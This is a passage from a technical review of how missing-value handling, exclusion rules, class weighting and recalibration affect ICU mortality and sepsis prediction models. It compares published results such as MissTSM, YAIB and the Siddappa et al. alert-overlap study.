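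MissTSM's mortality result uses a different measure. In their 2025 preprint, Neog and colleagues report 57.84% for MissTSM on PhysioNet 2012, compared with 42.7% when SAITS filled the gaps and 39.5% with forward fill. They label these figures F1 scores in the main text but accuracy in an appendix. The figures are more likely to be F1 scores, because predicting survival for every patient would give an accuracy of about 86%. F1 combines precision and recall at a single cut-off. For example, a model with a precision of 50% and a recall of 69% has an F1 of 58%.

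MissTSM's 15-point lead over SAITS is weak evidence against imputation because the classifier changed along with the treatment of gaps, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The data filled by SAITS went to a simple recurrent classifier, while MissTSM fed a transformer that had first learned to reconstruct hidden parts of its input.

The same preprint compares MissTSM with specialised models on the 2012 cohort, on what it describes as the task of predicting whether the ICU stay exceeds three days. MissTSM's AUROC of 0.822 was higher than GRU-D's 0.796 and SeFT's 0.781. mTAND, which interpolates, had the highest score, at 0.853.

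*A Statistical Approach for Modeling Irregular Multivariate Time Series with Missing Observations*, another 2026 paper, drops the time axis and replaces each variable's measurements with summary statistics. The example patient's two lactate results could become an average of 3.15 and a change of −1.9. Any variable measured at least once then has no gaps, however sparse its hourly row was. But a patient who never had a lactate test has no average, so the summary table still has an empty cell.

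## Does leaving gaps unfilled make predictions more accurate?

Nearly every mortality result so far comes from researchers who were introducing their own model and had chosen the patients and variables themselves. Sceptics suspect that how a model handles gaps explains little of the difference between such models. They think accuracy depends mainly on which patients a study includes, which variables it uses and how it prepares the data. The broadest evidence for this comes from van de Water and colleagues, who ran six ordinary models through one pipeline on four databases.

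### One pipeline on four databases

Their software, Yet Another ICU Benchmark (YAIB), gives the databases the same units, variable definitions and time scale, so one task definition works on all of them. For the mortality task, the models use the first 24 hours of the stay to predict death in the ICU from 48 variables that change over time and four that are fixed. The networks receive masks and forward-filled values. Logistic regression and boosted trees cannot process a sequence, so they also receive each variable's minimum, maximum, mean and count. Boosted trees, of which XGBoost is one version, add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. The same kind of automatic search tuned every model, and each AUROC below is an average over five rounds of five-fold cross-validation.

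| Model | AmsterdamUMCdb | HiRID | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.837 | 0.840 | 0.848 | 0.861 |
| Boosted trees | 0.845 | 0.844 | 0.857 | 0.877 |
| GRU | 0.839 | 0.848 | 0.860 | 0.876 |
| LSTM | 0.837 | 0.840 | 0.855 | 0.867 |
| Convolutional network | 0.840 | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.871 |
| Transformer | 0.841 | 0.849 | 0.859 | 0.869 |

On each database, the best and worst models were only 0.008 to 0.016 apart, and no model was best on all four. Moving the GRU from AmsterdamUMCdb to MIMIC-IV changed its score by 0.037. The models differed more in AUPRC. On MIMIC-IV, boosted trees scored 0.442 and logistic regression 0.397, so the choice of model has more effect on the patients ranked at highest risk.

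Every model in the table received a grid with its gaps already filled, and YAIB includes no imputation-free design. Its results support the claim that the type of network matters little once forward fill and masks have handled the gaps, but this pattern does not hold for every task. For predicting acute kidney injury hour by hour on eICU, logistic regression scored 0.728, boosted trees 0.846 and the GRU 0.909.

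### What an exclusion rule is worth

Van de Water and colleagues also ran the mortality task on HiRID with the minimum stay cut from 30 hours to 24, which adds patients who were dead or dying when the prediction was due. With no other change to the task, the GRU's AUROC rose from 0.848 to 0.882 and its AUPRC from 0.394 to 0.461.

The score for logistic regression, the simplest model, rose from 0.840 to 0.872 with the lenient rule, which was 0.023 higher than the best network's score with the strict rule. A researcher who compared those two models' scores without noticing that the rules differed would conclude that networks were not worth the effort.

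Van de Water and colleagues ran this experiment because *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark* (Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2021) had reported much higher scores for the same task on the same database. That benchmark records HiRID in five-minute columns, carries the last value forward and, after 24 hours, predicts death in the ICU. Its GRU had an AUROC of 0.900 and its transformer 0.908. Van de Water and colleagues estimate that the exclusion rule accounted for about half of the difference. They attribute the rest mostly to additional variables in the HiRID benchmark, especially drugs. Records of drugs, such as those given to maintain blood pressure, contain information about doctors' decisions that no method of handling missing values could provide.

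### Better features, same gaps

Simple features also did well on the HiRID benchmark. Yèche and colleagues gave logistic regression only the final five-minute column, which after forward fill contains each variable's latest value, while the transformer received all 288 columns. Logistic regression scored 0.890, only 0.018 below the transformer.

Boosted trees started slightly lower, at 0.888, with an AUPRC of 0.546. Yèche and colleagues then added four features for each variable: its minimum, maximum and mean so far, and the share of columns with a measurement. The AUPRC rose to 0.626, ahead of the transformer's 0.610. The last feature reflects how often staff took measurements, so part of the gain may come from the pattern of testing. The order of the top models is also uncertain, because only about 185 of the 2,231 test patients died.

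Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, separated the information in patients' measured values from the information in when and how often they were measured. Pike trained on 7,762 MIMIC-III patients and tested on 21,682 patients from later years at the same hospital, predicting death in hospital after 48 hours. With 42 features, mostly the latest values, the AUROC was 0.849. Adding summaries of each variable's severity, variability and rate of change raised it to 0.870, and then adding the frequency and timing of measurements raised it to 0.876. A further 405 features helped little.

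Within this hospital, information about the course of the illness improved predictions about four times as much as the pattern of testing did. A model that receives only the latest values would gain more from a summary of the earlier ones than from a better way of handling gaps.

In *A Statistical Approach for Modeling Irregular Multivariate Time Series with Missing Observations*, Nie, Wu and Kuo (2026) go furthest in this direction. They describe each variable with four numbers: the mean and standard deviation of its measurements, and of the changes from one measurement to the next. If a patient has no measurements of a variable, the method sets the variable's mean to the training average and the other three numbers to 0. It still imputes, but only once for each variable a patient lacks entirely, instead of in every empty hour.

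In predicting death in hospital from 48 hours of data, XGBoost with these features had an AUROC of 0.857 on PhysioNet 2012 and 0.859 on MIMIC-III. The best network in the comparison on PhysioNet 2012, which turns each record into a line graph and classifies the image, scored 0.851. GRU-D scored 0.857 on MIMIC-III. These leads are smaller than the variation between cross-validation folds, and Nie and colleagues copied the networks' scores from earlier papers. It is therefore safer to conclude that a standard classifier using 148 numbers per patient matches the specialised networks than that it beats them.

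### The same patients with gaps filled and unfilled

Nie and colleagues also ran a test that is rare in this literature, in which they kept the patients and the classifier the same and changed only how they handled the empty cells. XGBoost can run with those cells left empty, while logistic regression needs them all filled. The table gives the AUROC for predicting death in hospital.

| Input | XGBoost, PhysioNet 2012 | XGBoost, MIMIC-III | Logistic regression, PhysioNet 2012 | Logistic regression, MIMIC-III |
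|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps left empty | 0.811 | 0.833 | not possible | not possible |
| Average fill | 0.814 | 0.833 | 0.644 | 0.704 |
| Forward fill | 0.850 | 0.857 | 0.707 | 0.761 |
| Straight line between measurements | 0.853 | 0.859 | 0.732 | 0.764 |
| Four summary numbers | 0.857 | 0.859 | 0.843 | 0.834 |
| Mask only | 0.709 | 0.702 | 0.564 | 0.603 |

Leaving the gaps empty was no better than filling them with the average, and clearly worse than forward fill. On PhysioNet 2012, forward fill led by 0.039 in AUROC and by 0.072 in AUPRC, several times the variation between folds. (Forward fill was also ahead for sepsis in the comparison by Siddappa and colleagues.)

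The result is probably due to how a tree uses the grid. Nie and colleagues laid out each record as one row, with a column for every variable at every time step. On PhysioNet 2012 that makes 8,170 columns, because the longest record has 215 steps and each step has 37 variables and a time. Each branch of a tree tests one column. A patient's latest lactate may be in any of 215 lactate columns, most of which are empty for nearly every patient. Forward fill copies the latest lactate into the last column, where a single branch can test it. This helps by putting a real measurement in a predictable place, even if the copied number is a poor estimate of what a new test would show.

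This would also explain why XGBoost did best with missing cells left empty in some of Le Morvan and Varoquaux's tests. Their tables had no time axis, so they had no earlier measurements to carry forward.

The test is limited because it ran XGBoost with one fixed setting of 100 trees, and XGBoost is not a network built to handle gaps, like SeFT or MissTSM. No such network appears in an equally controlled comparison on a mortality cohort. MissTSM's own mortality test changed both the classifier and the treatment of gaps.

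An experiment on other data suggests how much changing the classifier can contribute. *Masking the Gaps* (Neog, Daw and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the MissTSM paper, also reports forecasting tests with nothing deleted. The table gives the mean squared error on two sets of electricity transformer readings, averaged over four forecasting horizons. PatchTST is an ordinary time-series model, and the gaps in its input were filled with spline curves.

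| Data | Values deleted | MissTSM | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly readings | none | 0.278 | 0.330 |
| Hourly readings | 60% | 0.279 | 0.345 |
| 15-minute readings | none | 0.241 | 0.257 |
| 15-minute readings | 60% | 0.272 | 0.265 |

On the hourly readings, MissTSM had most of its lead even when no values were missing, so most of the lead came from parts of the network other than its gap handling. On the 15-minute readings, the lead disappeared once values were missing. PatchTST's error on the incomplete hourly readings also depended on the fill method, rising to about 0.45 when SAITS replaced spline curves. The readings come from machines and the missing values were deleted at random, so these results don't show how the methods would perform on patient records. However, anyone who tests a gap-handling network on ICU data could run the same check by including a few variables with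 complete records.

*MAGIC* (2025) compares both kinds of model at predicting death on PhysioNet 2012, testing its own imputing model, based on Gaussian processes, against GRU-D and STraTS. But it uses only five of the 37 variables, chosen by how well three Gaussian-process models, including MAGIC itself, predicted death from each one. The comparison cannot settle which approach is better, because these variables suit the Gaussian-process models, while STraTS was designed for sparse records with many variables.

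### Masks that almost predict sepsis

The mask-only score of 0.70 in the table above is well above chance, so the pattern of testing carries some information about death, though far less than the measurements do.

In contrast, Nie and colleagues found that the mask alone predicted sepsis well in the PhysioNet 2019 cohort. XGBoost with only the mask had an AUROC of 0.942, just 0.014 below its score with the measurements and gaps together. Logistic regression with only the mask scored 0.857, higher than with any of the filled grids. Nie and colleagues take this as evidence that patterns of missing data are powerful predictors of sepsis. The high scores may also come from leakage, meaning the input contains information that would not be available for a real prediction.

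The way Nie and colleagues label records is one source of doubt. The original challenge called for an hourly alarm, but they give each record one label, sepsis or no sepsis, and let the model use the whole record. The model can therefore use tests that doctors ordered after they had recognised sepsis, as Singh and colleagues' whole-record sepsis model could.

The model can also infer each record's length from the padding. Nie and colleagues put rows of zeros in front of the shorter records until all were as long as the longest, 336 hours. A record of average length, 38 hours, starts with 298 empty rows. Real ICU hours nearly always include at least a heart rate, so the mask shows where the padding ends. Record length and sepsis are likely to be correlated, because a long stay gives an infection more time to develop and an infection prolongs the stay. At the bedside, nobody knows how long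 the record will eventually be.

The results with the other inputs support the same explanation. The average-filled grid keeps the padding, and XGBoost scored 0.952 with it. With the four summary numbers, which contain neither the length nor the mask, the score fell to 0.900, and the AUPRC fell to 0.548 from 0.801 with the unfilled grid. Summary numbers also lose the order of events, which might also explain the drop. Giving every patient a window of the same length that ends before anyone suspected sepsis would separate the two explanations. Until someone does that, 0.942 is best treated as an upper limit on what testing patterns reveal about sepsis, and it has little bearing on mortality.

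### Predicting death from a wrong blood pressure

If accurate filling mattered for prediction, a model given the true values should beat every model given filled ones. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Curriculum-Aware Interpolate-then-Refine* while developing an imputer for vital signs. They took arterial blood pressure from MIMIC-III in five-minute steps and deleted 30% of the values, either at random or where the pressure was extreme. They then filled the gaps in several ways and trained a 1D-CNN to predict death in hospital from the pressure alone, so the classifier could not use another variable to make up for a bad fill.

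The error column gives the typical distance between filled and true values for random deletions, averaged over deletion rates from 5% to 30%.

| Fill | Error (mmHg) | AUROC, random deletion | AUROC, extremes deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed (recorded trace) | none | 0.679 | 0.678 |
| Average | 9.33 | 0.677 | 0.683 |
| Values from similar records | 5.27 | 0.680 | 0.685 |
| Huang and colleagues' imputer | 4.30 | 0.688 | 0.688 |
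| Straight line | 4.40 | 0.692 | 0.688 |

The straight-line fill scored higher than the recorded trace, 0.692 against 0.679. With about 1,200 cases, a difference of 0.013 could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues conclude that no fill is distinguishable from the recorded trace. Fill errors ranging from 4 to 9 mmHg made no detectable difference to predicting death. The recorded trace was itself incomplete, because the monitors had not stored 23% of the pressure values.

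Huang and colleagues suggest that filling a gap with a straight line removes noise, which helps a classifier when the signal is weak. When the extremes were missing, every filling method, even the crude average, gave better predictions than the recorded trace. This may also be because the network learned to treat the filling itself as a warning. A perfectly straight or flat stretch reveals a gap, and in this version of the test a gap meant an extreme pressure.

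Reconstruction error is a poor guide to how useful an imputer is for predicting death, because it weights every missing value equally, whereas the risk of death may depend on only a few. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 75 mmHg all day except for half an hour at 50. Of the day's 288 readings, 86 are missing, including the six low ones. One imputer fills all 86 with 75. It is wrong only on the six low readings, each by 25, so its root mean squared error is 6.6. Another imputer is 7 too high everywhere, so its error is 7.0. The first has the lower error, but it erases the day's only dangerous episode. The second shows half an hour at 57, still below the common alarm threshold of 65.

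Huang and colleagues found the same conflict in their data. They scored how well each fill recovered the share of time a patient spent above, below and within the normal range, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than filling with the average. When extreme values were deleted, filling gaps with a straight line scored 0.14 and filling them with values from similar records scored 0.65, although the straight line had the smaller reconstruction error. So an imputer with a small reconstruction error can still lose information that clinicians use, and a larger error can have no effect on predicting death.

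This experiment bears on vital signs that monitors record every few minutes, and it shows little about laboratory tests.

### Cleaning the data before any model sees it

Researchers also delete values and patients before choosing how to fill the gaps. In *Beyond the Model*, Subedar, Campbell and colleagues (2026) applied eleven such filters one at a time, mainly to MIMIC-III. They arranged seven vital signs in 24 hourly columns, filled the remaining gaps with 0 and trained a random forest to predict death in hospital or an ICU stay longer than three days.

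Some filters remove impossible values, such as a heart rate of 9,999,999 beats per minute in the raw data. Removing 507 of the 1,158,296 heart rate entries lowered the average from 98.6 to 90 and the standard deviation from 9,291.5 to 24.4. Such outliers hardly affect a random forest, but they could make a neural network much less accurate. A heart rate of 130 standardises to 0.003 with the raw figures, which is almost the same as the average, and to 1.64 with the cleaned figures. If a study skipped this step, its network could perform poorly because of the outliers, and readers could wrongly attribute the result to how the network handled gaps.

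Other filters remove patients. One drops every record with at least 17 of its 168 cells missing or zero, and another drops any patient with no vital signs recorded for two consecutive hours. Subedar and colleagues found that such rules shift the average vital signs of patients who died and patients who survived, and change which patients the model classifies correctly. They are inconsistent about whether the rules help, writing in one passage that all filters of this kind harmed mortality prediction and in another that the 17-cell rule notably improved F1. They used one classifier and no laboratory tests, and measured only accuracy and F1, so the size of the effect on AUROC is unknown.

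Their explanation of why the rules matter is convincing, though. Staff interrupt monitoring when they take a patient to surgery or a scan, so records with long gaps are not a random sample. YAIB's rules against sparse records may likewise remove the patients for whom a model's handling of gaps matters most, which could partly explain why the models it compared nearly tied.

### Why scores from different papers cannot be ranked

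GRU-D's scores on MIMIC-III vary widely between papers, and SeFT's vary almost as much on PhysioNet 2012. Horn and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.851 for SeFT, but Nie and colleagues list 0.739, taking their figures for networks from a later study. The task is the same, and both scores are for the 11,988 patients left after the same 12 exclusions. The difference of 0.112 is seven times the largest gap between models in YAIB. Both scores could be correct, since the papers may have split the data, chosen the settings and prepared the input differently.

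Results can depend on training choices that papers mention only in passing. Yèche and colleagues found that giving deaths extra weight in training, as Liu and colleagues do, lowered the transformer's AUPRC by 0.026 but left its AUROC unchanged. The choice of measure can also change which method ranks higher. In *Does Imputation Matter?*, Woźnica and Biecek (2020) tried seven ways of filling gaps with five classifiers on 13 datasets, none of them from an ICU. The method most often in the top three was filling with the average when ranked by F1, and filling from similar records when ranked by AUROC. Each of the seven methods came first for at least one combination of dataset and classifier.

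Liu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.805 for the convolutional model on MIMIC-III. This cannot be fairly compared with the 0.861 that logistic regression with imputation reached on MIMIC-IV in YAIB, because the two studies cover different years, variables and exclusion rules. Liu and colleagues' outcome may also include deaths in hospital after the ICU. On HiRID, the lenient exclusion rule alone raised logistic regression's AUROC by 0.032, more than half of the 0.056 gap between the two scores.

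## How the treatment of missing values changes calibration and who is flagged

Two mortality models with the same AUROC can give the same patient very different risks and rank different patients highest. A doctor acts on a single patient's risk or on a short list of flagged patients, and the way a model handles missing values can change both.

### The wrong risk from an average value

As an earlier lactate example showed, plugging in an average misstates the risk when the risk curve bends. Logistic regression has such a curve, and its formula gives the size and direction of the error. Suppose the risk of death depends only on lactate, and a model has learned the relation correctly from patients with a measurement:

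risk = σ(−3 + 0.6 × lactate), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

Another patient has no lactate result, and her true value is equally likely to be 1 or 5. A lactate of 1 makes the sum in brackets −2.4 and the risk 8%, and a lactate of 5 makes the sum 0 and the risk 50%. Her risk is the average of the two, 29%. If a pipeline fills the gap with the average lactate, 3, the sum is −1.2 and the model predicts a risk of 23%. It would predict about 230 deaths among 1,000 such patients, but about 290 would die.

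Filling in the mean lactate makes low risks too low and high risks too high. Below 50% the logistic curve bends upwards, so the risk at the mean lactate is lower than the average risk. Above 50% the curve bends downwards, so the reverse is true. For example, if the patient's other results add 3 to the sum, her two possible risks are 65% and 95%, which average 80%, but filling in the mean gives 86%.

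Muller, Scornet and Josse (2025), in *When Pattern-by-Pattern Works*, derived a correction for normally distributed variables. It divides the expected value of the sum, given what was measured, by √(1 + (π/8)v), where v is the variance of the part of the sum that depends on missing values. The resulting risk is within 0.036 of the true one. In the example, v is 0.6² × 2² = 1.44, so the divisor is 1.25, the sum becomes −0.96 and the risk is 28%. That is close to 29%, although a lactate with only two possible values is far from normal.

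A flexible model trained on filled records learns to correct the error, as described earlier. Logistic regression with average fill and no mask cannot, because it treats a filled 3 and a measured 3 alike. Adding the mask has the same effect as using a better fill value, which in the one-variable example is 3.52 and gives the correct prediction of 29%.

The mask is not enough once other variables matter. Suppose half the untested patients are like the first one, with a true risk of 29%, and the other half have other results that add 3 to the sum, for a true risk of 80%. Average fill gives 23% and 86%. Both pairs average about 54.5%, so the total number of predicted deaths is already right, and fitting the model would not change the fill value. The predictions stay six points too low for the first half and six points too high for the second. To correct them, the contribution of the other results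 would have to shrink from 3 to about 2.3 for untested patients only, which logistic regression can do only with extra terms or a separate model for each pattern of missing values.

Muller and colleagues simulated the separate-models approach with five variables and training sets of 500 to 50,000 cases. When missingness depended on the unseen values, it was the only method whose errors in classification, predicted probability and calibration all seemed to shrink to zero, though it needed large training sets. Filling gaps with the average and including the mask gave an error rate about 0.02 higher overall, but 0.05 higher for two of the patterns of missing values.

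Fitting a separate model for each pattern of missing values is practical when a few patterns cover most records. In 18 of the 20 real datasets that Muller and colleagues examined, the ten most common patterns covered more than 80% of the rows. In an hourly ICU grid, however, almost every patient has a unique pattern.

Another option is to average the risk over plausible values of the missing inputs instead of averaging the values first. In *Comparing imputation approaches to handle systematically missing inputs in risk calculators*, Mühlemann, Stange and colleagues (2025) tested this with SCORE2, a European calculator of cardiovascular risk. They hid the blood pressure and cholesterol of 359 women and tried to reproduce the risk the calculator gave with complete inputs. The two methods that kept a distribution of possible risks scored better than the three that returned a single number. The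 study compared the methods against the calculator's output, so it did not test how well they predicted which women became ill.

*Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless recommends deterministic imputation, which fills each gap with one fixed estimate. The paper favors this method because the imputation model leaves out the outcome, which nobody knows for a new patient, and because hospitals can easily apply it to future patients. The recommendation is compatible with the lactate example if the risk model is trained on records filled in the same way and is flexible enough to learn the correction. Deterministic imputation is unsafe for a calculator that someone else fitted to complete records.

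### Extra weight on deaths inflates every risk

Calibration can also go wrong for a reason unrelated to missing values. Deaths are rare, so many researchers multiply the training loss for each death by a weight w. Take a group of patients with identical inputs, of whom a share p die, and suppose the model predicts q for all of them. Their average loss is

−[w p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to q is zero, which gives w p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q). Solving for q,

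q = w p/(w p + 1 − p)

A weight of 9 multiplies every patient's predicted odds of death by 9, so a true risk of 10% becomes a predicted risk of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.9), or 50%.

| True risk | Risk reported with w = 9 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 79% |

The distortion does not change the order of patients, so it does not affect the AUROC or AUPRC. Liu and colleagues report only those two measures and do not state the value of their weight, so their model's outputs need recalibration before anyone reads them as probabilities of death.

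A common choice of w is the number of survivors divided by the number of deaths. The model then always predicts a 50% risk of death for a patient at average risk. Siddappa and colleagues made this choice, which would explain the very large calibration errors of their sepsis models before recalibration.

If w is known, the formula can be reversed to give p = q/(q + w(1 − q)). This is exact only if training reached the lowest possible loss, which it usually doesn't, so researchers tend to estimate the correction from data.

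### What recalibration can and cannot repair

The sepsis study used Platt scaling, which replaces each score s with σ(a s + b) and chooses a and b to fit the observed outcomes, ideally in patients not used for training. If s is the logarithm of the predicted odds, Platt scaling can completely undo a class weight w by setting a = 1 and b = −log w. For a weight of 9, b is −2.2, so a predicted 50% becomes σ(0 − 2.2), or 10%. Because the method estimates only two numbers, it works with fairly few deaths, but it cannot correct distortions that a curve of this form doesn't fit.

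Isotonic regression assumes only that the true risk never falls as the score rises. It sorts patients by score and merges neighbours until their death rates are in order. If five equal groups, from the lowest scores to the highest, have death rates of 2%, 6%, 4%, 15% and 40%, the second and third are out of order, so the method merges them and assigns 5% to both. The resulting step function can follow any rising curve, but each step needs enough patients. If the top step contains only ten patients, four of whom died, its 40% is very uncertain. Merging also creates ties, which can change the AUROC slightly. Muller and colleagues measure a model's miscalibration as the drop in its Brier score after isotonic regression.

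Neither method can separate two patients who have the same score. In the lactate example, a patient with a measured 3 and a patient with a filled 3 both get 23%, but their true risks are 23% and 29% respectively. If there are equal numbers of each, recalibration assigns 26% to both, which gives the right total number of deaths but is too high for the measured patients and too low for the others. A separate curve for patients without a test would solve this, but each curve would then be fitted to fewer deaths.

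Recalibration also depends on how completely outcomes are recorded. *The coverage gap in PREVENT*, an article on a cardiovascular risk calculator, points out that billing and health records can miss cardiovascular events, particularly in disadvantaged groups. A curve fitted to such records would predict too few events. Mortality models have less of this problem because deaths in hospital are much harder to miss. For both kinds of model, a curve fitted at one hospital may not suit another.

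### Similar AUROC, different patients

Siddappa and colleagues built ten pipelines on the PhysioNet 2019 sepsis cohort to find out whether the choice of imputation changes which patients a hospital would be alerted to. Nine filled in the missing values, using forward fill, average fill, chained equations, SAITS, BRITS, GRU-D as an imputer, and three autoencoders (networks that compress a row of data and rebuild it). The tenth left the values missing and let XGBoost handle them.

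The rest of the pipeline was the same each time. XGBoost, with fixed settings and no masks or time gaps as inputs, was trained on 28,235 patients and tested on 12,101. A patient's risk was the highest hourly probability during the stay. Each pipeline flagged the 1,211 test patients (10%) with the highest risks.

Siddappa and colleagues compared two lists using the Jaccard index, the number of patients on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten patients with six in common contain 14 different patients, so their index is 6/14, or 0.43.

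| Pipelines compared | Jaccard index | Shared names per ten flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Forward fill and any other | 0.40–0.45 | about 6 |
| Gaps left empty and average fill | 0.67 | 8 |
| Gaps left empty and the other seven imputers | 0.47–0.54 | 6 to 7 |
| Any two of the eight imputers other than forward fill | 0.50–0.75 | 7 to 9 |

Those eight imputers had hourly AUROCs between 0.722 and 0.733. Forward fill scored 0.787 and XGBoost with missing values left empty scored 0.744, so forward fill's unusual list of flagged patients came with a difference in accuracy. For 22 of the 28 pairs among the eight imputers, a statistical test found no significant difference in patient-level AUROC, yet the lists in those pairs overlapped by only 0.52 to 0.75. For one autoencoder and BRITS, which were 0.010 apart in AUROC, about a third of the patients on each list were missing from the other.

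The AUROC can stay the same while the list of flagged patients changes, because it depends only on how patients with sepsis rank against patients without it. If two patients without sepsis swap scores, the AUROC does not change, but one may replace the other on the list. Only 7.3% of the test patients had sepsis, so about seven in ten of those flagged did not have it, and many such swaps were possible.

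Most of the patients the pipelines disagreed on did not have sepsis. At the 10% alert rate, 26% to 30% of the patients each pipeline flagged had sepsis. But the pipelines also disagreed on some of the 880 patients with sepsis in the test set. Forward fill and one of the autoencoder methods both flagged 249, forward fill alone flagged 111, the autoencoder alone flagged 74, and neither flagged 446. So for 185 of these patients (21%), the alert depended on how the pipeline filled in missing values.

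Forward fill's extra detections tended to come late. In 63 of these 111 patients, it raised its first alert before the first hour labelled as sepsis, by a median of 5 hours. For patients whom both methods flagged, the median lead was 22 to 26 hours. Siddappa and colleagues offer two explanations but tested neither. Carrying an abnormal result forward may preserve a real warning, because doctors order tests when they suspect trouble, or it may keep a patient flagged long after she has recovered.

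The pattern held in both hospital systems and at other alert rates. Overlap was lowest when the list was shortest, with an index of 0.31 between forward fill and one autoencoder at a 5% alert rate. Patients with longer stays have more chances to reach a high maximum risk, so the researchers also tried five other ways of reducing the hourly risks to one number. Forward fill's overlap with the other treatments of missing values stayed between 0.36 and 0.46.

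The tiny hourly ECE after Platt scaling is weak evidence of good calibration because most of the bins were empty. Siddappa and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of predictions. The scaling was also fitted on rows used to train the classifier, which makes the result look better than it should. Calibration was clearly worse at the patient level, where the average predicted risk was between 3.3% and 4.5%, while 7.3% of patients developed sepsis. Platt scaling had adjusted the probability for a single hour, and a patient's highest hourly probability is not her probability of developing sepsis at some point in her stay.

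The study predicted sepsis, so how far its results apply to mortality is uncertain. The classifier used data from one hour at a time, and the researchers also ran SAITS, BRITS and GRU-D on single hours, so these imputers could not use the patient's history as they were designed to. Chained equations were used to produce one imputed dataset instead of several. Masks marking which values were measured might have made the lists of flagged patients more similar by giving every pipeline the same information about testing. The study also used only one split into training and test patients and one random seed.

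### How much would change anyway

The single split matters because models give different risks for the same patient even when nothing about the missing values changes. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) fitted a logistic regression with eight predictors to data from 40,830 heart attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. They then refitted it on 500 bootstrap samples, which are datasets drawn at random, with repeats, from the original patients. For a patient whose original predicted risk was 20%, the refitted models predicted between 15% and 25%.

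When the exercise was repeated with only 500 patients and 35 deaths, the predictions for a patient whose original risk was 20% ranged from about 0 to 80% across the refitted models. The AUROC barely reflected this instability, with 95% of the refitted models scoring between 0.77 and 0.82, but the calibration curves varied widely. At a treatment threshold of 10%, some patients with an original risk of 20% had a 15% to 20% chance of falling below the threshold in another model.

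Neural networks add a second source of variation because they start from random weights and process the training data in random order. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained logistic regressions and neural networks 100 times each on data from the same heart attack trial and on simulated patients. For the networks, changing only the random seed shifted individual patients' predicted risks about as much as drawing a new training set. Logistic regression was consistently more stable, although its overall accuracy was similar.

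One of their measures, the decision flip rate, is the share of all pairs of retrained models that put a patient on opposite sides of a threshold. If 30 of 100 models flag her and 70 do not, 2,100 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, or 42%. Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022), in *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, had already reported the same pattern for outpatient health records, where repeated training runs on identical data changed the results for individual patients while overall performance stayed stable.

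This work suggests a baseline that the sepsis study lacks, which is the overlap between two runs of the same pipeline with different training samples or seeds. Only disagreement beyond that baseline could be attributed to imputation. The confidence intervals that Siddappa and colleagues report don't provide this baseline, because they resample the test patients without retraining anything. The closest substitute is the pair with the highest overlap, in which one autoencoder method averages five noisy runs of the other. Although the two are nearly the same method, they disagreed on about one in seven flagged patients. Some of the lower overlaps must therefore reflect ordinary noise. But noise is unlikely to explain forward fill's overlap, because it is much lower and is consistent across alert rates and hospitals.

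For ICU mortality, Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, kept the treatment of missing values fixed and changed the model. A random forest and a logistic regression were trained on 39,046 MIMIC-IV admissions, with missing values filled with medians and marked by masks, and tested on MIMIC-IV and eICU patients together. The difference in AUROC between the two models was distinguishable from a preset floor of 0.05 in nine of 158 patient groups. Only one of the nine, patients with a cardiac diagnosis, was large enough for a reliable conclusion. The comparison shows that a model's average performance can hide a larger gap for one group of patients. It does not show how far two equally good models would disagree, because the logistic regression was weaker overall, with an AUROC 0.049 below that of the best model tried.

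### Calibration by imputation method

The most careful comparison of calibration across imputation methods, *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (Gao, Albu and colleagues, 2025), predicted whether a patient with a central venous catheter, a tube into a large vein, would develop a bloodstream infection from it within seven days. The data covered 30,862 periods of catheter use at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, 3.1% of which led to an infection. The model updated its prediction daily from 21 predictors. Several were often missing, including creatinine, which was missing for 87% of catheter periods.

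The study compared eight approaches and repeated the whole experiment on 100 random splits of the admissions to reduce the effect of a lucky or unlucky split. All the methods can be used on a new patient whose outcome is unknown. The missing indicator method fills every gap with the number 99 and adds the mask. The choice of 99 does no harm, because the mask's weight can cancel it.

The results include three measures of calibration. The observed-to-expected ratio is the number of infections divided by the number the model predicted, so it should be 1. The calibration slope should also be 1, and a slope below 1 means that high predicted risks are too high and low ones are too low. The estimated calibration index is the average squared distance between predicted risks and observed rates.

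| Measure | What Gao and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| AUROC, best day | mask with constant 0.782, median fill 0.776, single regression fill 0.768 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio, day 0 | random forest imputation closest to 1 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio, days 5 to 12 | median fill closest to 1, except on days 7 and 8, when random forest imputation was |
| Calibration slope with masks added | highest for chained equations |
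| Calibration over time | worse on later days for all methods |

The mask with a constant had the best AUROC and scaled Brier score, and it ran fastest. Gao and colleagues conclude that it was also better calibrated. Their day-by-day results are less clear, since median fill and random forest imputation came closest to the actual number of infections on most of the days they describe. The high calibration slope for chained equations probably comes from averaging the predictions of ten models, which pulls extreme risks towards the middle. This averaging improves calibration only where the slope would otherwise be below 1.

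Adding masks to the other methods improved all of them slightly and narrowed the differences between them. Chained equations gave much the same results whether or not the imputation model used the outcome during training, but Muller and colleagues found in simulations that including the outcome improved predicted probabilities. Gao and colleagues suggest that the results differed because their own predictors explained so little about infection (the scaled Brier score stayed below 0.04, where 1 is perfect) that the outcome provided little information about the missing predictors. Including the outcome may matter more in a mortality model, where the measurements predict the outcome better.

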